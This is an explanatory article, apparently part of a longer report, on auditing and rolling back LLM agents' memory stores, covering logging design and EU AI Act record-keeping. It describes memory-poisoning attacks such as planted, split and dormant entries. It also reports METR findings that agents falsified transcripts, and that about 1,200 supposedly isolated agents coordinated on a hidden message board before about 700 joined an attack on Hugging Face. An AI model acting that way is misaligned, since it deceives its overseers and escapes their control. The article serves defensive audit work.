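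Source labels also tend to disappear when an agent merges its notes. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, merged entries lost the limits set by their sources in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. A customer's comment could then look like company policy. Storing a label with each entry eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. But a labelling rule can be too strict. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. Summarising trusted and untrusted material separately avoids this.

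Source labels help most if the harness uses them well. In Gao and colleagues' tests, giving less weight to unreliable sources when retrieving entries cut the success rate of split attacks from 52% to 17%, but that of dormant entries only from 77% to 72%.

### Rollback

Once an auditor has found a planted entry, the operator can roll the store back to its state before the entry arrived. This also removes every good entry recorded since then, so it is often better to retract only the bad entry and whatever depends on it. A full rollback is better when the links between entries are missing or the attack involved many entries. Either way, the harness should add the correction to the event log as a new event and leave the earlier events in place for the auditor.

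Rollback can't reverse everything the agent did outside the store. Restoring the belief that the backup is corrupt won't bring back a server the agent has already wiped. Agents that use websites are especially hard to roll back, because submitted forms and sent messages are often final.

The model's input has to match the restored store too. If the harness corrects the store but leaves the planted instruction in the transcript, the agent may record it again. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a conceptual proposal without experiments, therefore argues that recovery must include the context and memory the model will use to choose its next action.

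Removing text from the input may not remove its influence on the model, because some servers keep the computation saved from earlier calls for a whole session. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the server kept this computation after the harness had abandoned a line of work. The discarded text was no longer in the request, but it changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the saved computation from the new request fixed all 25. They expect the problem mainly on servers that maintain a continuous session, not on those that reuse computation only when the text matches exactly.

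### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose that the agent wiped the old server at 09:30 and the operator wants to know why. The auditor needs the following records.

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The store's contents at 09:30 | Whether the recorded beliefs and plan supported the wipe |
| The exact input to the model | Which entries, messages and tool results the model could read |
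| The model's version and settings | Which system chose the action |
| The command the model proposed | What the model was trying to do |
| The command that ran, and its result | What actually happened |
| Any approval | Who gave it, when, and what they saw at the time |

The store and the model's input can differ. The store might have listed the checksum as failed while the harness, to save space, showed the model only ten other entries. An auditor who saw only the store would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the failure.

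An auditor also benefits from separate records of the command the agent proposed and the command that ran. If they differ, either the harness changed the command or something interfered with it. The falsified transcripts in METR's investigation show why the second record should come from a source the agent can't alter, such as the server that received the command.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' event format covers most of this list. It also records the safety rules that the harness checked and, if another agent delegated the task, who asked for it. The format stores only hashes of the documents the agent read, so an auditor can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recover a lost original. It deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

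Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one simulated attack, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 events, only one of which was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant event. But Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the scenario and the searches, and compared their format with a very basic log.

Shah and Kathrotia record more of the agent's internal changes, including what each compaction dropped and which earlier text each memory came from. They planted faults in 120 simulated runs, such as a lost user instruction or a reused approval, and had a program trace each failure back to its cause. The program found the exact step in 98.3% of the runs with the full records, 48.3% when the links between pieces of text were left out, and 16.7% with only a log of tool calls.

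The records were designed to reveal those faults, so real incidents would probably be harder to trace. The comparison still shows that tool calls alone reveal little about how a false belief entered the store. The overhead was again small, at roughly half a megabyte per thousand records, not counting the full transcripts they point to.

A complete reconstruction shows what the model could read and what it did, but it doesn't prove which entry caused the action, since an agent can ignore its own record.

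### Why a rerun may not give the same action

An auditor who sends the saved input to the model again may get a different action even if the records are accurate, because a model usually chooses each piece of its output at random from several likely options. Suppose an agent wipes the server in 4% of runs when its input contains a failed checksum. Fifty reruns would then have about a 13% chance of containing no wipe, even though the agent did wipe the server in the original run.

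The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and the tools may return different results now that the old server is gone. Another possible cause is the server's saved computation, which can affect a decision without appearing in the saved input. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording an identifier for it with each snapshot, or at least noting when the provider doesn't reveal one.

Nowaczyk wants every episode to be replayable for audit. A reliable replay applies the outputs recorded at the time and doesn't call the model again. Rerunning the model enough times shows how often it would choose the same action from the same input, which helps the auditor decide whether the wipe was a rare accident or a recurring behavior.

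### State outside the official store

An auditor could reconstruct one agent's store perfectly and still miss information the agent shared with others. In the OpenAI test, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board they had set up on a server meant for installing software. They used it to share findings and assign work, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

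An official store for each agent might have contained none of these shared plans, so an auditor has to look at every place where an agent can write, including caches and shared folders that nobody intended as memory. The investigators had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, but the agents had also used other boards, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. There was also far too much to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

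### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that moves a shop's database would probably not count as high-risk.

- The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use.
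- The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 26 sets a six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, as aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains.

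The Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market wherever they are based.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to National Law Review, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems in the listed uses from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

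Article 12 requires a record of events but doesn't mention beliefs, goals or plans. Its most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that a changed belief or plan is an event relevant to identifying risk, but this isn't in the text. The article also doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note.

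*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs aren't enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone was really supervising. This is an interpretation of the law, not a ruling. Technical standards may settle some of the details. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart was out for comment.

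### Privacy and deletion

A log that keeps everything conflicts with a person's right to have data about them deleted. Suppose the database agent has recorded a customer's name, address and declined payment while investigating a failed order, and the customer asks the shop to erase these details. Deleting the event would break the hash chain, but leaving it would keep the personal data indefinitely.

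*aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating its hashes from a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, which it encrypts and stores separately. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and adds an event recording the erasure, while the fingerprint stays in the chain. An auditor can still verify when the agent made a decision and what the outcome was, but can no longer read the details behind it.

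A fingerprint can reveal information if the original was easy to guess. Anyone who knows that an entry read either "payment accepted" or "payment declined" can calculate both hashes and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashes that also depend on a secret key, which prevents this as long as the key stays secret. They also recommend cropping screenshots or blacking out personal details before storage, because an auditor usually needs the image itself rather than a hash.

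Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so that an auditor who is investigating three events can receive the keys to those three and no others. The system calculates the keys in two steps, from a master secret to a key for each batch, and from that to a key for each event:

$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

In the formula, HKDF is a standard method for deriving one key from another, t identifies the batch and i identifies the event. The same inputs always give the same key, so destroying one event's key doesn't make the event permanently unreadable while the batch key exists. Anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again. Destroying the batch key also makes the other events in the batch unreadable, unless the operator first encrypts them again under new keys. The formula also implies that someone with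 the master secret could recreate the batch key. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

The operator also has to delete whatever the agent derived from the data. If the agent read the customer's address and later recorded that she lives near the warehouse, erasing the first entry leaves part of the information in the second. The transcript, summaries and other agents' stores may contain further copies. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original text for as long as any memory based on it exists, so that an auditor can trace the memory to its source. The operator would then have to delete the memory along with the text, and would need the links between entries to find every copy.
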